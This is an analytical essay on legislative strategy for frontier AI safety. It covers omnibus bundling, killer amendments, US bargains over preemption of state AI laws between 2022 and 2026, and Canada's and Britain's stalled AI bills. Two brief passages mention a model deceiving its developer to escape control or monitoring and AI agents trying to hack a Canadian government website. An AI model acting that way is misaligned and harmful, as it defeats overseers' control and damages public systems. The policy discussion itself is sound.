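The best evidence for attaching a measure to a bigger bill comes from Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001). Krutz counted a major bill as omnibus if it was unusually long and covered at least three of 19 broad policy areas or at least ten narrower topics. Of the 242 such bills between 1949 and 1994, over 98% became law. Krutz also followed 3,190 bills that Congress seriously considered from 1979 to 1994. Leaders attached 511 of them (16%) to an omnibus bill, and 98% of those became law, compared with 28% of the rest.

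Those figures don't mean that attaching a bill raises its chance from 28% to 98%, because leaders choose what to attach and have reason to leave out anything that might sink the package. The 98% does show that the hard part is getting into the package, but it doesn't account for what sponsors gave up to get their measures in.

Krutz therefore looked at which bills were added to packages. For a bill that otherwise had an even chance of being added, opposition within Congress raised that chance by about 30 percentage points, and opposition from the president raised it by 39. Leaders were using packages to get disputed measures past their opponents. In 1985 and 1986, for instance, they renewed the Small Business Administration, which President Reagan wanted to abolish, by putting the renewal in a larger bill that he wanted to sign.

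Bills on subjects divided among many committees were also more likely to be included in packages. In 1982 leaders added an airport programme to a tax bill, which spared them from coordinating nine committees. Frontier AI safety poses a similar difficulty because it falls under both Commerce and Judiciary. But prominent bills were much less likely to be included, which Krutz attributes to leaders' fear that members and the president would retaliate if they lost their say on major questions. A modest reporting duty for AI developers would probably be easier to include than a power to block the release of a model, especially after a year of front-page news about AI risk.

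Attaching a measure to a larger package works partly because most members pay attention to the package's main subject and little else. When a reporter asked Senator Robert Byrd whether he knew what was in the 1998 spending bill, he answered, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity." That inattention could help a frontier safety measure pass without a fight, but it could also let negotiators weaken the measure without anyone outside the negotiations noticing.

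### Why killer amendments rarely kill

Sponsors of a bill often warn that an unwelcome amendment will kill it. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, by Finocchiaro and Jenkins, counts an amendment as a killer only if the original bill would have passed, a majority prefers the amended version to the original, and the amended version then fails.

For example, suppose the clause that B dislikes is now worth +1 to A. A's 40 senators vote for it because they like it, and C's 25 vote for it to wreck the bill, so the clause passes with 65 votes. B then abandons the bill, which fails with 40. If A had voted against the clause despite liking it, A would have kept a bill worth +2 instead of ending up with nothing.

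Legislators can usually recognize such a trap and vote strategically to avoid it, but they fall into it when they can't explain the strategic vote to their constituents. The best-known case is from 1956, when Adam Clayton Powell, a New York Democrat, proposed to deny school construction money to states that defied the Supreme Court's desegregation rulings. The House adopted his amendment by 225 to 192 and then defeated the bill by 194 to 224. Northern members who wanted the schools built would have had to vote against civil rights to save the bill. Scholars have questioned whether enough southern Democrats supported the original bill for it to pass, but researchers later found party vote counts that suggest they did.

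Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for other killer amendments among the 134 measures that the House defeated on recorded final votes from 1953 to 2004. The House had first adopted an amendment by recorded vote in only 26 of these cases. After comparing who voted for each amendment with who voted for the bill, and then reading accounts of the debates, they found at most five likely killer amendments. One was a 1983 ban on using federal employees' health benefits to pay for most abortions, which turned liberal Democrats against a spending bill. All five date from before the mid-1980s, after which House leaders tightened their control over amendments.

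In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) traced 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that members had called killers, and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them.

These studies give safety advocates reason to doubt most warnings that an addition will defeat a bill, but they cover only votes that took place. They miss bills that leaders shelved because they feared an amendment. Senate leaders also have less control over amendments than House leaders do, and neither study settles how often killer amendments succeed in the Senate. The amendments that seem to have defeated bills were on subjects that voters cared about and understood immediately, such as race and abortion. For a frontier safety bill, the nearest equivalent may be a broad children's chatbot provision, which most senators would find hard to oppose in public even if it drove away votes the bill needed.

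### Comparing a package with a narrow bill

Advocates can compare a narrow bill with a package by multiplying each one's chance of passage by the share of the AI safety provisions' original strength it keeps. A narrow bill with a 30% chance of passage and full strength scores 0.30. A package that keeps 40% of the strength needs a 75% chance to match it, since 0.75 × 0.4 is also 0.30.

| Strength the package keeps | Chance it needs to match the narrow bill |
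|---|---|
| 80% | 0.38 |
| 60% | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 1.00 |

A package that keeps less than 30% would score worse even if it were certain to pass. But if the narrow bill has a 0.1 chance of passing, it scores 0.10, and the package that keeps 40% needs only a 0.25 chance to match it. Bundling is therefore most attractive to advocates who are unlikely to pass anything alone.

Krutz's figures can go into the same calculation. A measure already inside an omnibus bill, with a 98% chance of passing and 40% of its strength, scores about 0.39, which beats the narrow bill. But if the measure had only the average bill's 16% chance of getting in, the omnibus route would score about 0.06. If leaders refused to include it, advocates could still try the narrow bill, provided there was time.

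The comparison assumes that half the strength gives half the protection, which may be wrong. A testing requirement with no power to act on the results could be worth much less than half of a full licensing system. The comparison also assumes no existing protection. Suppose state laws already provide 20% of the full strength and remain in force if Congress fails to act. The narrow bill then scores 0.44, with 0.3 from the 30% chance that it passes and 0.14 from the 70% chance that it fails and the state laws remain. A package that overrides those laws and keeps 40% of the strength scores 0.40 even if it is certain to pass.

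Delay can reverse the result too. If the narrow bill could pass now and the package would take two years longer, the package would protect people for only three years of a five-year period. At 40% strength, it would score at most 0.24, even if it were certain to pass. The chance of settling every part in time also falls as negotiators add parts. A narrow bill that fails can be reintroduced. Two independent attempts, each with a 0.3 chance of passing, have a 0.51 chance of at least one success, although the second would come later and the public may have lost interest.

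The bargain can still fail after the president signs the bill. In the three-bloc Senate, B and C together have the 60 votes needed to repeal the safety rules the following year. The threat of retaliation restrains B, since A and C have 65 votes to repeal the platform rules. A trade lacks that protection when its benefits arrive at different times. If the platform rules took effect at once but an agency needed three years to write the safety rules, A would have little left to bargain with by the time B stopped supporting the agency's budget.

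Finally, nobody knows senators' preferences as precisely as the example assumes. The package with preemption needs all 60 of its supporters, so if each had a 1% chance of defecting, independently of the others, it would pass only about 55% of the time. The package without preemption could lose 15 supporters and still pass.

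## Trading federal override of state AI laws for platform rules

The three-bloc example assumed that some senators would vote for almost any package containing preemption. Real legislators with that priority wanted Congress to override state technology laws well before ChatGPT was released. Between 2022 and 2026, supporters of an override offered privacy rights, children's online safety and eventually rules on catastrophic risk in exchange. In 2025 they also tried to pass an override while offering almost nothing.

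### The privacy bills of 2022 and 2024

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) came closer to passing than any comprehensive federal privacy bill before it, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022. It would have limited the data companies collect and let individuals sue. Developers of certain algorithms would have had to evaluate them before use, and the largest holders of personal data would have had to assess every year whether their algorithms caused harm, such as discrimination in housing, jobs or credit. The committee had backed a form of testing before release four months before ChatGPT came out, though for a very different danger.

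In exchange, the bill would have overridden most state privacy law. It exempted some statutes, including Illinois's biometric privacy act, but would have overridden much of California's general privacy law, which voters had strengthened in 2020. The only two committee votes against the bill came from Californians. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker and also from California, said the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and she never scheduled a floor vote. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

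In April 2024 Cantwell and the Republican chair of the House committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, released a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). It kept the override, the right to sue and the duties on algorithms. Days before a scheduled committee vote in June, a revised text dropped the sections on civil rights and algorithms. Civil rights groups withdrew their support, House Republican leaders still objected to the right to sue, and McMorris Rodgers cancelled the vote.

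Neither bill addressed catastrophic risk, so their failure did not directly set back frontier safety. California's opposition in 2022 fits the earlier point that a federal package has to protect people better than existing state laws do. In 2024 negotiators dropped the algorithm provisions early, which lost them one group of supporters without winning over the other. The failures also left the states as the main regulators of data and software, and state legislators went on to write most of the country's AI laws.

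### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and automated decision systems, but spared laws that made AI easier to deploy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Republicans were using reconciliation, which requires a bill's provisions to affect spending or revenue, so senators made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported fears that the threat of losing funds would stop Texas from regulating AI.

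Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, then negotiated a compromise. Axios (2025) reported that they cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. But states would have had to prove that the exempted laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Critics attacked that wording, and Blackburn withdrew from the deal within two days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

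The compromise had no exemption for frontier safety. If it had survived, California and New York would have risked federal money by enforcing the frontier laws they enacted later that year. Axios (2025) later reported that Blackburn killed the ban mainly because she supported Tennessee's AI laws and had long campaigned for children's online safety. The people who preserved the states' power to pass frontier laws were therefore often motivated by other issues. Some safety advocates also based their case on such issues. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, argued that states would need to respond to new problems with online safety and the workforce over the next ten years.

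This was a shared campaign with no joint bill. It helped frontier safety and did it almost no harm, but it made the children's bills harder to pass. Axios expected the quarrel between Blackburn and Cruz to complicate those bills, and Cruz's committee would have to approve KOSA.

### Trying to override state laws without Congress

House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defence act, and President Trump publicly backed them. Members of both parties objected, and Congress passed the act in December without the override. Krutz found that leaders tend to keep prominent measures out of packages, and by then preemption was the most prominent question in AI policy. Negotiators can attach a measure to a must-pass bill, but opponents can still threaten to hold the bill up.

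On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The White House also directly pressured Republican allies in Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

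In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC answered that the commission lacked that power too. Colorado had already replaced its 2024 act in May with a weaker one based on notices to consumers, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

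Colorado's act dealt with discrimination, and the order did nothing for frontier safety. The order did change the bargaining, because an administration that can frighten states into weakening their laws has less reason to offer Congress concessions for an override. But a determined state can fight in court and may well win, so anyone who wanted a dependable override still needed a statute.

### The framework of March 2026

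On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", arguing that conflicting state rules would hinder American competitiveness. According to the law firm Steptoe, the framework would have let states keep their generally applicable laws, protections for children and consumers, fraud laws, zoning for AI infrastructure and rules for their own use of AI. These exceptions protected much of what the older agendas had won, but there was no exception for frontier safety laws. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

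Blackburn had released her own discussion draft two days earlier. According to Roll Call (2026), it included KOSA and the NO FAKES Act, would have required chatbot developers to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and would have ended Section 230's protections after two years. It also included the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions, according to Tech Policy Press. Some of the draft's titles had their own preemption clauses, but it had no single broad override.

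The two texts already outlined a trade. The White House wanted to override state AI laws, and Blackburn, who had killed the moratorium as an "AI amnesty", was now willing to help if Congress passed her bills.

### The Great American AI Act

Frontier safety became a serious part of the bargaining after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). On 4 June, they and two more members from each party released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft.

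Under the frontier rules described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. They would also have to hire a licensed auditor to check their compliance and judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department body that now works with companies voluntarily, would license the auditors, with funding of $100 million a year for three years.

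Most of these duties came from the states. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, found that parts of the transparency section were almost identical to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that some changes broadened the duties and others narrowed them. An incident would count even if nobody had been hurt, but the definition left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, a serious omission for anyone worried about loss of control.

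Bullock lists only five of the draft's 45 sections as noteworthy for catastrophic risk. Others would have funded AI teaching in schools, paid for scholarships, and set up prize contests for forecasting AI's effect on jobs. Employers planning mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor. Another section would have renewed until 2035 a law that lets companies share information about cyber threats. Some members were holding up that renewal because they disliked the agency involved.

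### What the three-year override would have covered

Section 121 would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI and enforced general laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's law would survive. The sponsor's account is the better guide, but the disagreement shows that the clause was hard to read.

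Bullock thinks the clause would have reached well beyond frontier laws, because courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice. He cites a case about California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs. The Supreme Court held that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. Similarly, a state might present a child-safety rule as a rule about offering chatbots to the public, but a court might strike it down if companies could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the clause would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material.

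This gave children's advocates a reason to oppose the frontier bill. The draft's sponsors had included many subjects in the package but no protections for children, whose advocates had the most to lose from the override.

### The case for one national standard

Bullock's argument for an override is stronger on safety grounds than the usual one about compliance costs. Illinois requires audits, but AI companies will choose and pay the auditors, who may compete to be the least troublesome. The state has little capacity to stop this, whereas the draft would have let CAISI write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke auditors' licences. California requires developers to publish safety frameworks, but xAI can comply with a short, general one. The draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard of quality.

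Bullock also points to 12 June, when the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone. He argues that without a statute, officials will keep improvising like this, with little protection for companies and no settled test of what is dangerous.

Brad Carson, ARI's president, replied that the bill would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both men's concerns went beyond the laws already in force. State legislators pass AI laws far more easily than Congress does, and an override would stop them from passing stronger ones as models improve. Bullock thinks losing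 the laws states would pass from 2027 to 2029 would be worse than losing the existing ones.

Timing matters a lot here. Suppose, using invented numbers, that state laws now provide 30% of the protection a full system would, and that this share would grow by 15 percentage points a year if Congress left them alone.

| Protection, % of a full system | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
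| State laws, no override | 30 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Federal law that never changes | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Federal law that officials tighten | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 |

The unchanging federal law is stronger when it passes but weaker over the three years. It matches the alternative if officials tighten it by five points a year. The argument therefore depends a good deal on how actively the Commerce Department would use its rulemaking power, and Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. Advocates who expect a more willing department after 2028 might value the legal powers more highly.

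Bullock concluded that the draft was the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He would have accepted what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress replaces state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports with federal rules on the same three subjects. He thought most safety groups and many children's advocates would then have supported the bill or stayed neutral. In their statements, ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI objected mainly to the override, which makes his prediction plausible.

 

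Other opponents would have been harder to win over. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits could expose trade secrets. The leaders of two unions, one for teachers and one for flight attendants, answered the draft with a "hard no". The draft had a title on the workforce, but it consisted mostly of data collection, studies and grants, which were worth too little to the unions to outweigh the loss of state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". The White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

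### Blackburn's trade with the White House

Four days after the draft appeared, Axios reported that the White House was talking with Blackburn about trading KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification for an override. Axios also judged that the House bill was not the likely vehicle for AI policy in this Congress. The Daily Signal's *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (2026) added the App Store Accountability Act to the list. None of the reported provisions concerned catastrophic risk.

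Accounts of the override differed. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) described a three-year block on state AI laws, but Axios attributed the three-year term to the House draft. Blackburn's office denied that it was seeking "blanket" preemption. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, the office's wording would have displaced only state laws on subjects the package covered. Under this narrower wording, state frontier laws would have survived, but frontier safety would have gained nothing. A broader block would have removed those state laws in exchange for platform rules.

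Blackburn had her own reasons to settle. IAPP noted that she was running for governor of Tennessee and wanted Trump's endorsement. But Axios soon reported that lawmakers, advocates and administration officials were resisting the trade and had different priorities.

### Two versions of the Kids Online Safety Act

Blumenthal and Blackburn first introduced KOSA in 2022. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but House Republican leaders, who feared it would lead to censorship, did not bring it to the floor. By June 2026 it had 76 co-sponsors in the Senate. Its duty of care covers harms such as eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

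The House wrote its own package, the KIDS Act, which combined 12 bills. Its version of KOSA would require only "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms, including sexual exploitation and threats of violence. The package left committee in March on a party-line vote. In June its Republican sponsor, Brett Guthrie, agreed with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, to add privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws. The House passed it on 29 June by 267 to 117, as Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported. The procedure required two-thirds of those voting, or 256 votes.

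Changing the federal standard from a ceiling on state laws to a floor helped turn a Republican bill into a bipartisan one, but it did not satisfy the Senate. Blackburn had made the duty of care non-negotiable, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), and Cantwell feared that platforms would use the House bill to get lawsuits dismissed. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously on 5 August. The committee also advanced three other children's bills, some of them on chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

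The children's bills were now moving without the override, which weakened the White House's bargaining position. Senators who wanted KOSA had less reason to accept an override of state AI laws if they could pass KOSA separately.

### Cruz's objection and the September draft

Cruz sent mixed signals about Blackburn's package. On 21 July he said he intended to bring it before his committee if she introduced it with a narrow override, and that he expected to support it, according to the insurers' association NAMIC (2026). But over the summer he told Trump in the Oval Office that the package had no realistic path through the Senate, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), citing Politico.

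On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the NO FAKES Act on its own by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz objected, saying the bill might restrict satire and other protected speech. The whole package was not before the Senate, but his objection showed that the chair whose help Blackburn needed would not yet accept one of its main parts. He had blocked a separate AI safety bill in the same way the day before.

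Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a different bargain with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The September draft paired a power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. According to the Reuters report that Stan summarised, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and a company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not published any text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

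Of these bargains, this one offered the most for frontier safety, because senators were trading federal power over dangerous models for the override. It had already lost time to the children's bills. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI that he had scheduled before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The delay may have mattered little if the senators were far from agreement, but it left them only a few months before the Congress ended.

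### Where the bargains stood in December 2026

| Measure | Furthest known stage | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Senate removed it from the budget bill | States would have risked broadband money by enforcing them |
| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | No exemption for them |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal duties would have replaced them for three years |
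| Blackburn's package | Negotiations | Probably none, if the override was as narrow as her office said |
| KIDS Act | House passed it | None |
| Senate KOSA | Commerce Committee approved it | None |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Negotiations | Federal duties and a blocking power would replace them |

By the end of November, Congress had not enacted a general override of state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan had turned the frontier part of their draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose override covers risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, much as Bullock had recommended. On 19 November Trahan went further, calling for "floor preemption", which would leave in force state laws more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported.

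A federal floor would remove most of the safety groups' objection, though someone would still have to decide which state laws count as more protective. A company that has to follow a stricter California law gains little from a federal standard, so Republicans who have sought an override since 2025 would have less reason to vote for one. With Democrats short of 60 seats in the new Senate, Trahan's allies may have to offer those Republicans something else or accept a ceiling on at least some subjects.

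## When the most disputed part delays the rest: Canada and the United Kingdom

Governments in Canada and the United Kingdom need no 60-vote majority in their elected chambers, so a party with most of the seats can usually pass whatever it brings to a vote. Canada's AI act was in the same bill as two privacy acts, and all three lapsed in January 2025 before a final vote. British ministers planned a short bill on testing frontier models, decided to add copyright, and never introduced it. Packages like these can stall even when the government has enough votes, because every part has to be ready at the same time.

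### The arithmetic of a shared delay

Suppose a bill has three parts, and legislators have a 50% chance of settling each one before the session ends, when unfinished bills normally lapse. If the parts are independent, legislators have a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of settling all three. The odds in later sessions depend on whether earlier agreements hold.

| | Passes in session 1 | By session 2 | By session 3 | Average wait |
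|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part alone | 50% | 75% | 88% | 2 sessions |
| Three parts, agreements hold | 12.5% | 42% | 67% | 3.1 sessions |
| Three parts, everything reopens | 12.5% | 23% | 33% | 8 sessions |

Elections and new ministers tend to reopen old agreements, so a real package probably falls somewhere between the last two rows.

Some parts are also harder to pass than others. If two parts each have a 90% chance of passing and the third has 20%, the package has a 16% chance, and removing the hard part raises that to 81%. Unless bundling changes the chances of the individual parts, a package cannot be more likely to pass than its hardest part.

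The 12.5% figure is wrong when the parts are not independent. A stable government helps every part, and a political crisis hurts them all. Suppose each part has an 80% chance of passing in calm sessions and a 20% chance in turbulent ones, and half of all sessions are calm. Each part still averages 50%, but the package now passes 26% of the time. Competition for time lowers the package's chances. If a committee has only enough hours to settle two of the three parts, the package can't pass that session.

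Bargaining can also change a bill's chances of passing, since a party may concede on privacy to get what it wants on AI. Sponsors can cut a part that is delaying the rest, so a long delay is partly their choice.

### Canada's three-part bill

Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27 in June 2022. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* describes it as "bundling three distinct legislative initiatives". The Consumer Privacy Protection Act would have replaced the privacy rules in PIPEDA, a 2000 statute. A second act would have created a tribunal to hear appeals and impose penalties. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems.

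AIDA included risk assessments, measures against bias, public reporting, ministerial orders and new criminal offences, according to WeirFoulds' *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private-Sector Privacy Law*. If a high-impact system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered a company to stop using it. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, which the government expected to take about two years to write. It also defined harm as injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual, which fits an unfair loan decision better than a catastrophe.

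Combining privacy and AI in one bill made some sense, since AI systems use personal data and the same department handled both subjects. It was also convenient, because the privacy half came largely from a 2020 bill and was already under development when the minister wanted to act on AI. The government held no public consultation on AIDA before introducing it.

The House of Commons had a chance to separate AIDA from the privacy acts at second reading, when MPs vote on a bill in principle. The Speaker ruled that AIDA differed enough from those acts to need its own vote. In April 2023 MPs approved both parts in separate votes and sent them to the same committee.

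The committee heard 137 witnesses and received 113 briefs. When hearings began in September 2023, Champagne said the government would amend AIDA, but he did not provide the full text until late November, so witnesses spent two months commenting on a draft that the government intended to change. The amendments listed kinds of high-impact systems, such as those used in hiring, health care and policing, added duties for developers of general-purpose models, and brought the text closer to the EU's AI Act.

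Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, told the committee to pass AIDA but said the amendments still ignored the collection and labelling of training data. The Assembly of First Nations and civil society groups called the bill's AI part "democratically illegitimate" and warned of lawsuits, according to The Hill Times' *AI bill 'democratically illegitimate' and litigation 'likely' without proper consultations*. The committee held its last scheduled hearing on 14 February 2024, gave members until 14 March to submit amendments, and planned to start voting on individual clauses after Easter.

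Members took up the privacy act first and got stuck on the tribunal, which opponents thought would slow enforcement, so they never reached AIDA. Even if the committee had finished the bill that autumn, it would have been hard to pass, because from the end of September a dispute over government documents about a green technology fund took up most of the Commons' debating time. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation, and the Governor General prorogued Parliament at his request, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill.

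### How far bundling explains the Canadian failure

AIDA and privacy reform delayed each other. Hearings on AIDA used up time that the committee could have spent on privacy, and the privacy tribunal later held up AIDA. The political crisis would have stopped either of them in 2025, so AIDA alone does not explain why privacy reform failed.

The earlier privacy bill, C-11, is a rough comparison because it contained the privacy act and the tribunal but no AI act. It also lapsed, when Parliament dissolved for the 2021 election. The American privacy bills of 2022 and 2024 failed too, and they had no frontier safety provisions. But C-11 had only nine months in Parliament, while C-27 had more than two and a half years. A privacy bill with as much time as C-27 and no AI act would have had a better chance than C-11 did.

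If the government had split the bill in November 2023, when it published its AIDA amendments, the privacy half would have had about ten months before Commons business stalled. The tribunal would still have divided the committee, but members would have had more time to settle the dispute or drop the tribunal.

AIDA's main problems were poor consultation and vague drafting. Both would have hurt a separate AI bill too, but bundling may have made them worse. Attaching AIDA to privacy proposals that had been debated for years let the government introduce a new regulatory system that had not been debated at all. A separate AI bill would have needed its own place on the timetable, and ministers would probably have consulted on it first. But without the privacy bill, Canada might not have had an AI bill in 2022.

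Bundling therefore probably explains a good part of the delay to privacy reform but rather less of AIDA's failure, because AIDA would have needed rewriting and proper consultation even in a separate bill.

### What Bill C-36 leaves uncovered

On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36, the third attempt at this privacy reform in six years, according to Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026). It would replace the same part of PIPEDA as C-27 and would still rely on people's consent to the use of their data. Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* reports that it contains neither an AI act nor the tribunal. Those two parts had caused the most trouble in C-27.

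Children's online safety also has its own bill, the Safe Social Media Act, which ministers presented as a companion to the privacy bill in a Government of Canada (2026) news release. Some bundling remains in the choice of regulator. C-36 would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission (Gowling WLG, *Bill C-36 timeline of developments*), where a commissioner would take over private-sector privacy from the existing Privacy Commissioner.

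Separating the subjects removed an obstacle to privacy legislation, but nobody was obliged to reintroduce the AI half. Solomon said in 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, so the absence of a second AI act also reflects a change of policy. DLA Piper observed that the end of C-27 left the country without broad federal AI rules. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, made a similar point in testimony to a Commons committee, published by openparliament.ca, saying that AIDA would have imposed *ex ante* measures, which apply before any harm occurs.

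C-36 has none of the four core duties on catastrophic risk that CSIS found in other frontier frameworks, and it would not let a minister order a dangerous model off the market. Canada has had a voluntary code for generative AI since 2023 and opened an AI Safety Institute in 2024, but the institute does research and cannot compel companies to do anything. In its 2026 national strategy, the government promises to make safety "paramount", but the strategy creates no legal duties.

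Researchers reported in autumn 2026 that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. A privacy law like C-36 is relevant to such an incident mainly if the agents obtain personal data. It would be of little use if agents damaged a power grid without accessing anyone's records.

As written, AIDA would not have filled this gap, because it focused on harm to individuals. Its main value for frontier safety was that the amended version covered general-purpose models and let officials write regulations. A government alarmed by the events of 2026 could have tightened those regulations much faster than it could pass a new act.

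### Britain's short testing bill

The British plan was much closer to a bill on frontier safety alone. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. After the party won the July election, ministers planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models to the government's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The Guardian reported in June 2025 that the bill was meant to address fears that advanced models could endanger humanity.

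The bill was late before anyone added to it. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, from early 2025, reported that ministers had repeatedly delayed it because they feared a backlash from the new Trump administration, and did not expect it before the summer.

Copyright, meanwhile, was in dispute in another government bill, on data. In December 2024 ministers had proposed to let developers train on published work unless its owners opted out, and musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the data bill that would have made developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Commons removed it and the Lords put versions of it back several times, until ministers promised to publish reports on copyright and AI. The bill became law in June 2025.

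That same month the Guardian reported that ministers wanted to include copyright rules in the AI bill. This in effect moved the dispute from the data bill, which was almost finished, to a bill that ministers had not yet published. The move helped the data bill, but the AI bill now depended on a settlement that artists and developers had not reached.

Adding copyright also helped the AI bill less than a similar addition might help a bill in Washington. In the Senate example, platform rules attracted 35 votes. Labour had a Commons majority of more than 150 and could have passed a testing bill by itself. The government would have welcomed the support of well-known musicians but did not need it, and adding copyright exposed the bill to the full risk of delay.

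The King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the bills the government planned for the new session, did not include the AI bill.

### The reasons ministers gave

By autumn 2026, Kanishka Narayan, AI minister under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, was using copyright to argue against a new bill. He said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that lawyers found the claim of illegality overstated. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that training on unlicensed work can infringe copyright, but that owners generally enforce their rights through civil lawsuits. Developers therefore face the risk of being sued, not a ban on building models.

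A rule about copying in Britain also leaves most of the danger unaddressed. In the closest thing to a test case, Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and the rule does not make them test a model before they sell it to British customers.

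| When | Position of ministers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Put the bill off until summer | Alignment with Washington |
| June 2025 | Wanted to add copyright rules | A dispute left over from the data bill |
| October 2026 | Saw no need for a frontier bill | Copyright law already limits training |
| November 2026 | Wanted international principles first | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |
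| December 2026 | Rejected a legal duty to test | Fear of losing access to models |

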